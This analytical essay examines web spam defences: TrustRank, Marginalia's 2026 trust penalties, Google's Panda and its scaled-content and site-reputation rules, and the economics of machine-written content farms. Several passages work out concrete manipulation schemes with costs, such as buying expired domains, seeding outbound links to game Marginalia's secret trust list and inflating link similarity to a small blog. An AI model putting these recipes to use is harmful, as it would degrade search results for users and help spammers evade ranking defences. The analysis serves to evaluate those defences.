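A pattern detector has very little to find in the last row, where each helper is a page with ten links, nine of them harmless. This disguise costs as much as a car at 50 cents a page, but a small business could afford it at language-model prices, so the limit on spammers' budgets that Benczúr and colleagues relied on is no longer much of a constraint.

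If the engine counts each registered domain once, as it should after the case of the 1.4 million host names, a thousand helpers need a thousand domains, at roughly $10 a year each. Filling every domain with 15 pages would cost $7,500 at the content farm's rate and about $255 with a language model. The language model would therefore cut the cost of the whole farm by about 40%, from $17,500 to a little over $10,000, most of which is the price of the domains. This makes counting by domain a much stronger defence than inspecting the text, although it treats a large free blog host with thousands of independent writers as a single source.

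Machine-written text also weakens defences against planted links. Mishne, Carmel and Lempel detected spam in blog comments by comparing the vocabulary of the post, the comment and the page the comment linked to. They reasoned that spammers want to link unrelated pages, such as a personal blog and a pornographic site. A language model can write a comment that discusses the post. The linked page may still be off the subject, but a spammer can have one on the same subject as the post written for a cent or two.

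Old domains are especially valuable to spammers because they come with outside links, the L in the formula. Links often remain after the pages they point to are gone. Eiron and colleagues found that about 6% of the pages that others linked to no longer existed or never had. If a site's owner lets the domain lapse, anyone can register it, and PageRank gives the new site full credit for links made to the old one. To keep those links looking natural, the new owner used to need someone who could write about the old site's subject. Now he can have a language model refill a defunct birdwatching site with articles about birds, then add a few links to his customers' sites.

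In March 2024 Google added expired domain abuse to its list of spam offences, defining it as buying an expired domain mainly to manipulate rankings with content of little value. A search engine could go further and discard a domain's old links whenever the domain changes hands, but then every honest business that buys another along with its website would lose those links too. A change of owner is also not always obvious, especially if the new pages look like the old ones.

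Machine-written link networks exist, but nobody has shown how common they are. The clearest case is the 32 sites that He and Govindan found linking to customers of the SAPE network. Visokay and colleagues found a low share of machine text on the best-linked domains, which suggests that machine-written sites had not used link farms to reach the top of the link graph in large numbers by August 2026. This evidence is limited, because only a farm's helper pages have to be cheap to produce. A spammer who sells something expensive can pay a person to write the target page, and a detector that reads only that page will class it as human.

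## Ranking by distance from trusted sites: TrustRank (2004) and Marginalia (2026)

In personalised PageRank, the surfer jumps only to chosen pages, so a link farm's pages no longer get a score just for existing. *PageRank Beyond the Web* (2014), a survey of the method's uses, explains that ordinary PageRank measures importance in a whole network, while the personalised form shows what lies around the chosen pages. *Topic-Sensitive PageRank* (Haveliwala, 2002) used the personalised form to give each subject its own ranking. For each subject, the surfer jumped only to pages that a web directory listed under it, and the search engine weighted the rankings by how well each subject fitted the query.

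*Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) adapts the same calculation to fight spam. The surfer jumps only to a seed set of sites that a person has inspected and judged honest. A site scores well if a surfer who starts from the seed set is likely to reach it.

### How trust weakens and splits

TrustRank depends on good pages seldom linking to bad ones, which Gyöngyi and colleagues call approximate isolation. Someone who writes a useful page has little reason to send readers to spam, so a link from a good page is evidence that the page it points to is also good. But spammers often link to good pages to look respectable, so a page's own links to good pages are almost no evidence of its quality.

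Good sites sometimes link to spam. Spammers post links on message boards that nobody moderates. They also build honey pots, which are pages that combine useful content, such as copies of software manuals, with hidden links to spam. When trusted sites link to the manuals, their trust passes on to the spam.

Each step away from a seed is another chance for such a mistake, so trust should shrink with distance. One method, dampening, multiplies trust by a constant at each step. With a constant of 0.85, a page one link from a seed gets 0.85 of the seed's trust, and a page two links away gets 0.72. The other method, splitting, divides a page's trust among its links, because people who list hundreds of links have probably checked each one less carefully than people who list three. If each seed has a trust of 1, a page that receives half of one seed's trust and a third of another's ends up with five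 sixths.

TrustRank does both at once, by changing a single term of the PageRank formula:

Trust(X) = (1 − c) × s + c × (Trust(T₁)/n₁ + Trust(T₂)/n₂ + …).

Here c is the damping factor, and s is 1 divided by the number of seeds if X is a seed and 0 otherwise. PageRank uses 1/N in place of s for every page, so a search engine can compute trust with its existing PageRank program.

Gyöngyi and colleagues illustrate this with a web of seven pages, four good and three spam. Two of the good pages, 2 and 4, are the seeds. After 20 rounds they have the highest scores, 0.18 and 0.15. Page 4 mistakenly links to page 5, which is spam, and that link gives page 5 a score of 0.13, higher than the 0.12 of page 3, which is good. Page 1 is also good, but no page links to it, so its score is zero.

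On real pages, splitting reduces trust more than dampening does. If every page has 50 links, a page one click from a seed receives 1.7% of the seed's trust from that link, and a page two clicks away receives 0.03%. A page can still build up trust if many trusted pages link to it, so the score only loosely measures distance.

### Choosing 178 sites out of 31 million

The researchers used AltaVista's complete index from August 2003. They grouped its several billion pages into 31,003,946 sites and counted a single link from one site to another if any page on the first linked to any page on the second.

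Nobody could inspect all of these sites, so the researchers looked for the ones from which trust would spread furthest. They reversed every link and ran PageRank on the result, so a site scored highly if it linked to many sites that also linked to many others. They also considered starting from the sites with the highest ordinary PageRank, since searchers see those most often, but reversed PageRank chose slightly better seeds on artificial webs.

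The reversed ranking put a lot of spam at the top because some spammers had copied the whole Open Directory, a web catalogue edited by volunteers, and their copies linked to a vast number of sites. The researchers took the top 25,000 sites and removed those that the major web directories did not list, which left about 7,900. They inspected the first 1,250 by hand and kept 178.

They rejected so many because a seed had to be free of spam and also be controlled by a clearly identifiable organisation, such as a government body, a university or a company. Such a site was less likely to deteriorate soon. This is a sensible precaution, but it favours institutions. A hobbyist's excellent site on mosses could not have been a seed and could get trust only through links, and institutions rarely link to hobbyists.

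Wu, Goel and Davison, in *Topical TrustRank*, showed that the choice of seeds also favours some subjects. They computed trust for 65 million pages from a January 2001 crawl, starting from about 194,000 pages in the Open Directory. The subjects with the most seeds, such as games and regional information, supplied most of the trust held by the top 50 pages. A spammer who fools a few pages in a well-represented subject can therefore outrank good pages in a neglected one. Wu and colleagues proposed computing trust separately for each subject and adding the results, so that a subject with 100 seeds would count as much as one with 10,000. They conceded that this also raises the ranking of spam in the small subjects.

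### What a farm can still gain

Under TrustRank a farm's pages have no share of the random jumps, because none of them is a seed. Without that share, the farm formula for the target's score T shrinks to the part that comes from the outside score L:

T = c × L / (1 − c²).

The number of helpers no longer affects the target's score, so a farm with a million helpers does no better than a farm with one. A farm without trusted links has no score. Even a spammer who copied the whole web would get no score, because none of the copies would be seeds.

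The farm can still multiply any trust it receives from outside. With c = 0.85, it receives 0.85 × L, and the links back and forth between the target and its helpers multiply that by about 3.6, as in ordinary PageRank. Suppose the farm gets one link from a page that has 100 times the average PageRank in trust and 50 outgoing links. The target then scores about 6 times the average. Under ordinary PageRank, a thousand helpers would give it a score of 460 times the average. To match that score under TrustRank, the spammer would need about 75 such links.

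The spammer therefore has to spend his money on links from trusted sites or sites near them, and machine-generated content makes those cheaper too. The honey pots of 2004 contained copied manuals, which a search engine could recognise as duplicates, but a language model can write new tutorials on anything. At 1.7 cents a page, the text would cost $170 per link if one page in 10,000 attracted a link from a well-trusted site, though that rate is only a guess. That is far more than another helper page costs, but still affordable.

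The seeds also become tempting targets. Each of the 178 seeds receives 1/178 of the random jumps, which gives it about 26,000 times the average PageRank on a web of 31 million sites. A spammer would need about 57,000 helper sites to match that under the ordinary formula. If he buys or hacks one seed, he gets that score immediately and can link from the seed to any site he likes.

Seed sites change owners, and Wu and colleagues warned that a spammer might have taken over an expired domain on the list. Finding valuable old domains has also become easier. In *Page Rank in 2025*, Bertasi (2025) asked Common Crawl users for feedback on a side project to find expired domains that might be worth buying. Common Crawl has published link graphs since 2017, so a buyer can check which sites link to a domain before paying for it. An engine can reduce the risk by inspecting its seeds regularly, which is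 feasible with 178 sites but not with 194,000.

### The test against PageRank

To compare the two rankings, Gyöngyi and colleagues sorted all sites by PageRank and split the list into 20 groups that each held 5% of the total score. The top group had 86 sites and the bottom group had 5 million. They drew 50 sites at random from each group, because a plain random sample would have consisted mostly of tiny sites that searchers rarely see.

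Gyöngyi judged these 1,000 sites himself, which took weeks. He had learned to recognise spam by watching experts, and the paper acknowledges that using an author as the judge could bias the results. He could not use 252 of the sites, mostly because they had vanished, were empty or were second names for other sites. The 252 include 43 he could not assess, mostly East Asian sites without an English translation. Of the remaining 748, he classed 613 as good and 135 as spam.

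The researchers then sorted the sites by TrustRank into groups of the same sizes. Almost a fifth of the sample sites in PageRank's second group were spam, as were half of those in its ninth and tenth groups. TrustRank's top five groups contained almost no spam. The spam sites in PageRank's second group fell by seven groups on average, while good sites mostly stayed where they were.

Spam was much more common in TrustRank's lower groups, making up 31% of the sample sites in the eleventh. The top ten groups held 55% of the good sites in the sample, and 86% of the sample sites in them were good, which implies that they still contained about 55 of the 135 spam sites. TrustRank evidently worked very well for the first few hundred or thousand sites on the web, where errors are most visible, and only moderately well after that.

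Wu and colleagues ran an independent test on about 350,000 Swiss sites, of which a Swiss search engine had labelled 3,589 as spam. PageRank left 90 of the labelled sites in the top ten of 20 groups. TrustRank left 58, and the version that computed trust separately for 20 subjects left 42. Random divisions of the seeds left between 46 and 74, so dividing them by subject probably helped. Several refinements, including dropping the less trusted half of the seeds in each subject, reduced the number to 33.

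This test used 20,005 seeds from a web directory, and 95 of them (about 0.5%) were on the search engine's list of spam. About 1% of all Swiss sites were on the list, so a seed was still about half as likely to be spam as a typical Swiss site. The careless choice of seeds may explain why TrustRank removed a smaller share of the spam here than in the first experiment, though the two webs also differed in other ways.

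### The sites that trust does not reach

More than 13 million of AltaVista's 31 million sites had no incoming links. TrustRank gives them all a score of zero, whether they are good new sites or spam. Gyöngyi and colleagues thought this did not matter much, because PageRank already ranked such sites at the bottom. But trust also fails to reach many pages that have incoming links. Even with the 194,000 seeds from the Open Directory, about 80% of the 65 million pages that Wu and colleagues studied got no trust.

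A search engine that demotes everything it has no reason to trust will therefore mostly penalize honest authors. In the same crawl, about 8 million pages fell to a lower group when TrustRank replaced PageRank. Wu and colleagues checked 148 of them by hand, and only 30 (20%) were spam. With separate trust scores for each subject, 50 of the 164 demoted pages they checked (30%) were spam.

Gyöngyi and colleagues suggested that a search engine could combine the scores with its other ranking signals or use them to decide which sites its staff should look at first. The second use does less harm because a person checks a site before the engine acts against it, but machine-generated sites now appear much faster than people can inspect them.

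### Marginalia's search for a better link score

Google also uses distance from good sources, but it does not publish those sources. Marginalia's *Trust in Ranking* (2026) gives the exact penalties of a working trust system, though Marginalia keeps its list of trusted sites secret. Marginalia is an independent search engine for non-commercial websites, which Google tends to rank below shops and large publishers. Lofgren, a Swedish software engineer, started it in February 2021 and has worked on it full time since summer 2023.

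According to Marginalia's *Astrolabe* (2021), Lofgren's first ranking algorithm was a weighted count of the links to each domain, counting only links from sites that the engine had indexed thoroughly. For the query "mechanical keyboards", nine of the first ten results were personal blogs. The next day, 2 October 2021, he posted on Marginalia's log about experimenting with personalised PageRank, which the Stanford group had called virtually immune to commercial manipulation in 1998.

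Marginalia still uses the method. Its documentation page *Domain Ranking Sets* explains that the operator can enter a list of domains for the surfer to jump to. An operator who likes a particular blog can enter it and get a ranking that favours the sites around it.

But the benefit was limited. Marginalia's *A new approach to domain ranking* (2023) reports that personalised PageRank can give decent results at the very top. With ordinary PageRank, Lofgren found spam conspicuously high in the ranking. In a later discussion on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, he called personalised PageRank a very weak factor in his results. It mainly sets the order in which the engine reads its index. Each query has a time limit, so the engine finds highly ranked sites first, but after that the page's text matters more.

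In 2023 he tried replacing the links themselves. The new surfer moves from a site to a similar one, and two sites count as similar if the same sites link to both. Marginalia's *Creepy Website Similarity* (2022) compares this to an online shop that recommends what other customers also bought. If a sites link to the first site, b sites link to the second and m sites link to both, the similarity is

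m / √(a × b).

For example, if 20 sites link to one blog, 45 link to another and 12 link to both, the blogs' similarity is 12/√(20 × 45) = 12/30, or 0.4. The value is 1 if exactly the same sites link to both and 0 if no site links to both. Marginalia found this ranking "remarkably resistant" to existing ways of manipulating PageRank. The pages in a link farm usually link only to the site they promote, so that site shares no linking sites with honest ones.

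But a spammer who knew the formula could adapt to it. Suppose 100 sites link to a respected small blog. The spammer registers 300 domains that each link to both the blog and his own site. Now 400 sites link to the blog, 300 link to his site, and 300 link to both, so the similarity is 0.87. The surfer is then likely to move from the blog to the spam, although only the spammer has linked to his site. The domains would cost about $3,000, and the text would cost very little. If the blog were instead a famous site with 100,000 incoming links, the similarity would be only 0.05, so small trusted sites are the most exposed. Nobody seems to have tried this on Marginalia, which probably has too few users to justify the expense.

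### The trust system of January 2026

In January 2026, after Lofgren fixed some bugs in the engine, its results contained more spam and content-farm pages. He responded with a trust system that he described as almost naive. He chose a large set of domains with almost entirely human-written content and little spam. The engine sorts every other domain by its direct links to and from this set, and subtracts a penalty from the ranking score of the domain's pages, with larger penalties for larger sites.

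| Links between the site and the trusted set | Penalty, under 250 pages | Penalty, 250 pages or more |
|---|---|---|
| Site is in the trusted set, or its status is unknown | 0 | 0 |
| Five or more, in both directions | 0 | −0.5 |
| Five or more, from trusted sites | 0 | −1 |
| Five or more, to trusted sites | −3 | −4 |
| Fewer than five, in both directions | −5 | −7 |
| Fewer than five, from trusted sites | −5 | −8 |
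| Fewer than five, to trusted sites | −5 | −10 |
| None | −15 | −25 |

The post does not explain every label in the code, so the table is based on the most natural reading, in which "reachable" means trusted sites link to a site and "linking" means the site links to them.

A site of 5,000 machine-written pages with no links to or from any trusted site falls into the last row, and each of its pages loses 25 points. Each page of a hobbyist's 100-page site with one link from a trusted site loses 5 points, or none if four more trusted sites link to it. Marginalia acknowledges that these points are hard to compare with the rest of the score, but they are meant to push an unconnected site out of the results unless hardly any other site covers the subject.

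The system gives no site a bonus. Marginalia considers this an advantage because ranking by popularity makes popular sites more popular. A well-connected newspaper and a well-connected personal blog both start from zero, and their order depends on their text and other factors, such as the number of advertising networks on each site.

Because Marginalia counts only direct links, a link farm cannot pass trust along. If a trusted site links to one of a spammer's pages, his other domains gain nothing, and he does not get the 3.6-fold multiplication that TrustRank allows. A compromised trusted site also does less damage. In TrustRank it can pass on a large part of its score, while in Marginalia a single link from it moves a large spam site only from −25 to −8, and the spammer needs links from five trusted sites to reach −1. The drawback is that an honest site two clicks away from the trusted set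 gets the same penalty as one with no connection to it.

### Links that the spammer can make himself

The rows for links to trusted sites are the weak point, because anyone can add such links for free. If the spammer with 5,000 pages adds one, his penalty drops from 25 to 10, and with five it drops to 4. He can lower it to 3 by splitting his pages among 21 domains, so that each has fewer than 250, and putting five outgoing links on each domain. The domains cost about $210 a year. In TrustRank the same links would not help him, because trust passes only from the linking page to the page it links to.

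Marginalia argues that an attacker would need significant effort to get two-way links with sites on an unknown list. This is true of the rows with the smallest penalties. But the list's secrecy does little to stop him from linking out, because he does not need to know which sites are on it. Suppose he links to 500 independent blogs and one in 50 of them is on the list. He would expect to hit ten trusted sites and would have about a 97% chance of hitting at least five. Lofgren also got similar results using websites posted in a public Hacker News thread as the trusted set, so an attacker could start with that thread.

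A spammer could even work out parts of the list of trusted sites, because Marginalia's code, link graph and search results are all public. He could put up 50 small test sites, link each one to 20 different blogs, and see which test sites rise in the results. This would be slow, since Lofgren said he recrawled the web only about every ten weeks. Secrecy is more useful for protecting the trusted sites. If their names were public, their owners would face offers to buy their domains, requests for paid links and attempts to break in.

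Lofgren could close the gap by ignoring a site's own outgoing links, but that would also make things harder for new sites, which have nothing else to offer at first. Marginalia concedes that its system already makes it harder for newcomers to get established, and expects the problem to solve itself as they take part in the web, for example by linking to other sites. A new site of 50 pages that links to one trusted blog goes from −15 to −5 immediately, but a program can add such a link as easily as a person can.

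Newcomers also had trouble before the trust system existed. In the Hacker News discussion, the owner of an ad-free personal site complained that it did not appear in the first five pages of results for his own name. Lofgren asked for the address so he could look into it. This is a good remedy on an engine that one person runs for a small audience, but it would be hard to offer to the owners of millions of sites.

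The system does not work well across languages either, because sites rarely link to sites in other languages. Even a good Portuguese site would look unconnected to a mostly English list. Lofgren therefore applies the penalties only to English queries. The obvious solution would be a separate list for each language, just as Wu and colleagues used separate seeds for each subject, but that requires people who can judge sites in Portuguese, Polish and so on.

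Whoever chooses the list builds their taste into the ranking. Lofgren noted that the Hacker News list leaned towards technology. Earlier, after complaints in 2021 about right-wing extremism in the results, he had changed the relevance of some domains by hand, and he did the same for a group of Baptists who kept telling video game fans that they were going to hell. He acknowledged that the result might have "a somewhat left-wing feel", because he had gone after what was most visible in ordinary searches, where communist sites appeared less often. If the list is secret, users can check for such a tilt only by looking at the results.

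### How well it works

The evidence for the trust system is Lofgren's own impression of the results for his usual test queries. He reports that these queries became almost useless for testing because the results were now too good, with very little spam. The two exceptions he mentions are "search engine", which still returned too many pages about search engine optimisation (raising a site's rank), and the video game "Elden Ring", which returned a Reddit thread among the best results.

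He gives no counts, and no one else judged the results. A fair test would have used queries he had not tuned the engine with, and judges who did not know which version produced which results. It would also have counted the good sites that disappeared, which are hard to notice when the list looks clean. Still, his success with the Hacker News list suggests that the system does not depend on one particular choice of sites.

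The test queries also cannot measure how well the system would resist spammers who had read the post. The content farms in the January 2026 results had built their sites to rank on Google and had no reason to link to independent blogs, but they could add five such links to every site with a few lines of code.

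## Google against content farms, 2008 to 2026

Lofgren can check Marginalia's results himself, but Google's search engine is far larger, and spammers have strong reason to study it. Google's longest fight has been with content farms, which publish cheap articles in bulk. Hyung-Jin Kim, a Google engineer, recalled that the farms got thousands of articles on each topic by paying students 50 cents an article. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's notes, *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), he started Google's page-quality team about 17 years before the call, around 2008, to work out which source on a subject was authoritative.

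Google's published methods did little against content farms. Most farms did not hide or copy text, and an article called "How to clean a coffee maker" matched that query as well as any page could. Farms also tended to have respectable PageRank, because they kept all their articles on one large domain with many genuine links. The best-known farm was Demand Media, which owned eHow. It used a program to choose topics by what people searched for and what advertisers would pay. Wired reported in 2009 that the company published about 4,000 articles and videos a day and usually paid $15 for an article. At $5 in ad revenue per thousand views, such an article earns back the $15 after 3,000 views, or three a day for less than three years.

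### Panda (2011)

In February 2011 Google changed its ranking in the United States to demote sites full of thin or copied text. Google said the change noticeably affected 11.8% of queries. People outside the company first called it the Farmer update, but Google called it Panda, after the engineer Navneet Panda.

Amit Singhal and Matt Cutts, who led Google's work on ranking and on spam, told Wired how they had built Panda. Google showed sample sites to outside testers and asked them, for example, whether they would give a site their credit card number, or give a child medicine on its advice. Engineers then looked for measurable features that separated the sites people trusted from those they didn't, and used those features to score the rest of the web. Google also had an extension for its Chrome browser that let users block sites they disliked. It used these blocks to check the scores but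 not to compute them. Panda demoted 84% of the several dozen domains that users blocked most often.

Google warned that weak pages on one part of a site could lower the ranking of the whole site. This hurt the farms' business model, because each cheap page they added could now reduce traffic to their other pages. It also made the boundaries between sites important. HubPages, an article site that had lost much of its traffic, moved each author's articles to a separate subdomain in the summer of 2011 and reported that some authors' traffic recovered.

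Google made Panda part of its main ranking system in January 2016. Panda's weakness is that it learned from pages that looked careless to human testers. In 2011 bad writing was a fair sign of a bad site, because a student paid 50 cents had no time to write well. But a language model writes tidy paragraphs at almost no cost, and a tester might well trust them.

### The quality score in the trial documents

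Google says little about how it ranks pages today, and most of what outsiders know comes from the US government's antitrust case. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Hearings in 2025 considered remedies, including whether Google should have to share data with rivals. Google therefore had a reason to stress how much work its ranking signals had taken and how easily rivals could copy them, while the government had a reason to trace the signals to user data that Google's monopoly had helped it gather. The notes summarise what Kim, a Google employee, told Google's lawyers and its expert witness, the computer scientist James Allan, and are not sworn testimony.

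Kim divided ranking into relevance and quality, much as Castillo and Davison did in 2010. Relevance depends mainly on the anchor text of links, the words on the page and users' clicks, including how long people stayed on a page before returning to the results. Quality, which Google's engineers call Q*, is a trustworthiness score that stays largely the same from query to query and belongs mostly to the site rather than the page. PageRank is now one input to the quality score, and Kim described it as "a single signal relating to distance from a known good source". TrustRank is based on the same idea, although the notes don't list the good sources or describe how Google measures the distance.

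Engineers set almost all the signals by hand; the exceptions use language models. For many signals they choose a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays near 0 for low values, climbs steeply around a threshold and levels off near 1. Suppose, for illustration, that a signal counts links from good sites and that x links score 1/(1 + e^(−(x − 100)/20)). Then 60 links score 0.12, 100 score 0.5 and 140 score 0.88, while 1,000 links score almost the same as 200. The curve limits what a spammer can gain from volume, but a spammer who knows the threshold can stop buying links at 140. Kim pointed out that a leak of Google documents had disclosed the names of parts of the ranking system but not the curves or thresholds. He argued for setting signals by hand because engineers then know what to fix when something breaks.

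Kim also said that people complain most about page quality, and that AI makes it worse. He gave no figures, but few people are better placed to know, and the admission was not in Google's interest.

How much of the quality score depends on links is still unclear. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported Allan as testifying that most of the quality signal "is derived from the webpage itself". But in Mehta's ruling on remedies (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion*, 2025), those words come from a question the plaintiffs' side asked Allan. Mehta quoted it because it seemed to concede that user data plays only a small part in the score. He found that quality measures come "largely from sources other than user data". Nobody in the passage was comparing a page's text with its links, so it doesn't prove that links hardly matter, as some marketers concluded.

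Mehta called PageRank a key quality signal. He described it as measuring how many links a page has and how important they are, then quoted Kim's definition, which starts from known good sources, as if it meant the same. The difference matters for spam because only a score of the second kind gives zero to a link farm that those sources don't link to, directly or indirectly.

### Spam scores and the pages behind Gemini

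Google also tries to keep spam out of its index before ranking begins. Elizabeth Reid, its head of search, told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that Google crawls trillions of pages, scores them and tries to leave out those with no value to users, such as pages heavy with spam. The spam score also affects how often the crawler returns to a page. Judge Mehta noted that the evidence did not establish how much the spam score relies on data about users' behaviour.

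Judge Mehta ordered Google to give qualifying competitors the spam score and address of each document in its index, and the dates when Google first saw and last crawled it. Google does not have to share its quality and popularity scores. Gabriel Weinberg, the head of DuckDuckGo, had testified that his company would immediately use the spam scores to decide which sites to crawl. But each competitor gets only one copy, because Mehta did not want rivals to depend on Google's continuing work. The copy will go out of date quickly, since it won't cover domains that spammers fill the following month.

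Google's chatbot Gemini finds web pages through a different system. A language model has no information about events after its training, so for many questions Gemini first retrieves some pages and bases its answer on them, a step called grounding. Reid testified that Google does this with FastSearch, which is quicker than ordinary search because it retrieves fewer documents, but produces lower-quality results than the full ranking. FastSearch relies on signals from RankEmbed, which works like a dense retriever.

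The opinion does not explain how much the quality score counts in FastSearch. If the score counts for less there than in ordinary search, a fluent page from an obscure site has a better chance of shaping a chatbot's answer than of reaching the first page of results. Marketers have tried to get into such answers. Google's definition of spam now includes attempts to manipulate the AI-written answers in its search results. *Google Search Update*, from a company that sells optimisation software, dates this clause to 15 May 2026.

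### Scaled content abuse: the rule of March 2024

Google's older rule against mass-produced text targeted automation. In April 2022, Google's John Mueller told website owners that text from machine-learning tools still counted as automatically generated and so broke the rules. *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Google moved away from this position after ChatGPT appeared. In February 2023, Google accepted appropriate use of AI and objected only to automation meant mainly to manipulate rankings.

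Late that year the marketer Jake Ward described an "SEO heist". He had taken the list of pages on Exceljet, a site of spreadsheet tutorials, and used AI to publish about 1,800 articles on the same topics for a startup called Causal. Ward claimed 3.6 million visits. But according to figures that Rijo cites, Causal's traffic had fallen to 190,000 visits by the middle of December, from about 610,000 at the start of October. Causal was selling software, but a similar scheme could make money from advertising. At 1.7 cents a page, the text would cost $31. At $5 per thousand visits, 3.6 million visits would bring in $18,000, and the scheme would make a profit even if Google stopped it after 1% of them.

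On 5 March 2024 Google replaced the automation rule with one against scaled content abuse. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) defines this as generating many pages of content mainly to manipulate rankings and not to help users, "no matter how it's created". Google says it made the change because nobody can always tell whether low-quality text came purely from a program. Its current spam policies give examples such as AI-generated pages that add no value, scraped text that has been translated or reworded, and pages stitched together from several sources. They also forbid spreading the pages over several sites to hide their number.

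This approach avoids the problem of detecting machine text. Detectors miss the output of some of the newest models, so a rule about authorship would miss careful spammers. It would also punish honest sites, such as a shop that uses a language model to tidy its product descriptions. But purpose is hard to observe too. Two companies might publish the same 5,000 pages on train connections between towns, one because its customers ask for them and the other to attract search traffic, and no one could tell them apart by reading the pages. Google's *Why keeping spam out of Search is so important* concedes that its language systems cannot recognise unhelpful pages from their content alone. Google looks for behaviour instead, and won't reveal which techniques it uses.

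Google has never published how many pages, or what rate of publishing, would break the rule. This prevents spammers from staying just under the limit, but it also leaves honest publishers with large catalogues unsure whether they comply.

Google enforces the rule partly through SpamBrain, its machine-learning system for spam, which demotes sites without notice. Google's staff can also take a "manual action", which comes with a written notice and a chance to ask for reconsideration. Practical Ecommerce reported widespread manual penalties in March 2024 against sites with a lot of AI-generated and low-grade text.

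Google can also cut off a content farm's income from Google-served advertisements. Its rules for publishers forbid these advertisements on pages that break the spam policies, and since December 2024 it has also rejected advertisements that lead to sites it has removed from search by manual action. A demotion reduces a site's visits, but losing the advertising reduces what the site earns from every remaining visit, including those that don't come from Google's search results. A farm can switch to another advertising network, though probably a worse-paying one. Marginalia cannot cut off income this way because it sells no advertising on other people's sites.

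### Renting a good site's reputation

Google says it generally presumes that a page, even a new one, matches the quality of the rest of its domain. This gives a page on a trusted site an advantage regardless of its own quality, so publishers have sold space to outsiders. Google gives the example of a medical site that hosts an advertiser's page about the "best casinos".

Google banned this practice in the same March 2024 announcement and began enforcing the ban in May. Outside the European Economic Area, it can still demote such pages by hand. Inside the area, it now treats them as separate from the main site and ranks them on their own merits. The European version seems the better design for this purpose, because it removes the borrowed reputation without requiring Google to prove a motive. However, it works only after someone has noticed the rented pages, and it does not cover publishers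 who fill their own sites with articles written by a language model.

### What Google claims to have achieved

Alongside the 2024 rules, Google released a core update, a broad change to its ranking systems. Google predicted that this core update, combined with its efforts since 2022, would reduce low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 40%. A 26 April revision of its *New ways we're tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024) raised the figure to 45%. Google did not publish how it chose the searches, who judged the pages or what share of results was low-quality beforehand. A 45% reduction would leave 5.5% of results low-quality if the share had started at 10%, and 22% if it had started at 40%. The figure also covers two years of ranking changes, so it doesn't show how much the new spam rules contributed.

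Since then Google has announced a series of spam updates, its name for notable improvements to its automatic spam detection, which also runs between updates. The table's dates and durations up to 2024 and for June and August 2026 come from Google's status pages. The others come from Search Engine Roundtable (2025) and Rijo's *Google's spam update ends after nearly 14 days; violating sites risk demotion* (2026).

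| Spam update released | Time to take full effect | Days since the previous one finished |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March 2024 | 14 days 21 hours | 138 |
| 20 June 2024 | 7 days 1 hour | 92 |
| 19 December 2024 | 7 days 2 hours | 175 |
| 26 August 2025 | about 27 days | 243 |
| 24 March 2026 | 19.5 hours | 183 |
| 24 June 2026 | 2 days 1 hour | 91 |
| 18 August 2026 | 2 days 16 hours | 53 |
| 24 September 2026 | 13 days 16 hours | 34 |

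The gaps have shrunk quickly since the summer of 2025, which suggests that Google finds more to correct or can correct it faster. Speed matters because machine-written sites recover their costs soon. A domain with 1,000 machine-written pages costs about $27, which it earns back after 5,400 views at $5 per thousand. With 200 visitors a day, that takes 27 days, a week less than the shortest gap in the table.

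Google has become less open about the size of its updates. It announced what share of queries Panda and Penguin affected, but would not give Search Engine Roundtable the same figure for the August 2025 spam update. Search Engine Journal's *Google Confirms August Spam Update Is Complete* (2025) reported muted effects in early data from outside companies that track rankings. Google also does not publish how many sites it has demoted by mistake. Search Engine Land's *Google June 2026 spam update done rolling out* (2026) assumes that every update hits some sites that do not spam.

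### Looking for the operator instead of the text

Spam is hard to detect from a single fluent page, but someone who runs hundreds of accounts leaves traces across them. *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, by Mathur, Liu and colleagues, describes a system Google researchers built to find such traces on online video platforms, where spammers upload masses of AI-generated clips. One part of the system groups accounts that a single person or script probably controls, using signals such as the timing of their activity and their use of programming interfaces. Another part checks the accounts' posts for stories that follow one template and for uploading at a speed no person could manage, then passes a summary to a language model, which judges the whole channel.

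The system targets clusters of related accounts in which a certain share post synthetic material, so it mostly spares individual hobbyists trying out AI video tools. Adding accounts also works against spammers, because each new account gives the system more to compare.

For stories read by a synthetic voice, 95% of the channels that the language model marked for automatic removal were marked correctly, and the model caught 83% of the channels that should have been removed. For sexual material, 95% were again marked correctly, but the model caught only 68%. The researchers set the thresholds high because they would rather miss spam than remove an honest creator. Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026) report in another version of the paper that the system removed 130,000 channels in 50,000 clusters over six months. That averages only 2.6 channels per cluster, so either most spammers run very few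 channels or the system detects only parts of their networks.

Search Engine Journal speculated that Google could apply something similar to web pages. Neither version of the paper claims this, and it would be harder on the web. A video platform can monitor every account's logins and uploads, but a spammer can spread websites over many hosts and register them under different names. Spammers still want to be paid, though, and He and Govindan found that a shared advertising account can connect a spammer's sites. If that account is with Google, Google can make the connection without a crawler.

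### Evidence from live results

An independent study of Google's results appeared just before the 2024 rules. Janek Bevendorff, Matti Wiegmann, Martin Potthast and Benno Stein tracked the results of 7,392 product-review searches for a year on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. They got Google's results through Startpage, a search service that passes them on. For comparison, they used a plain text-matching engine to run the same searches on ClueWeb22, a large research collection of web pages.

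Only a small share of the product reviews in the collection used affiliate links, which earn the author a commission when a reader buys something, but most of the pages that the commercial search engines returned did. Pages with more affiliate links tended to have simpler text, and higher-ranking pages showed more signs of optimisation for search engines. Google's updates reduced the spam only temporarily. Google objected that product reviews are a small part of what people search for. That is true, but spammers also earn the most per visitor from them, so one would expect the defences to fail there first. The study cannot establish how much of this text was machine-generated, and its data end before the rule on scaled content.

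In July 2024, less than three months after Google announced its 45% reduction, the Wired reporter Reece Rogers found AI-assisted rewrites of news stories in Google's news results. Some ranked above the originals, including Wired's own. Rogers did not take a systematic sample, so these examples don't show how common the problem was. But they are hard for Google to excuse, because it had already indexed the originals, which were older and came from much better-known sites.

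Graphite found that machine-written text made up a far smaller share of Google's results than of new articles, which suggests that Google keeps much of it from ranking high. This is not quite a test of the spam rules, because Google would have ranked many of those new articles low anyway for lack of links.

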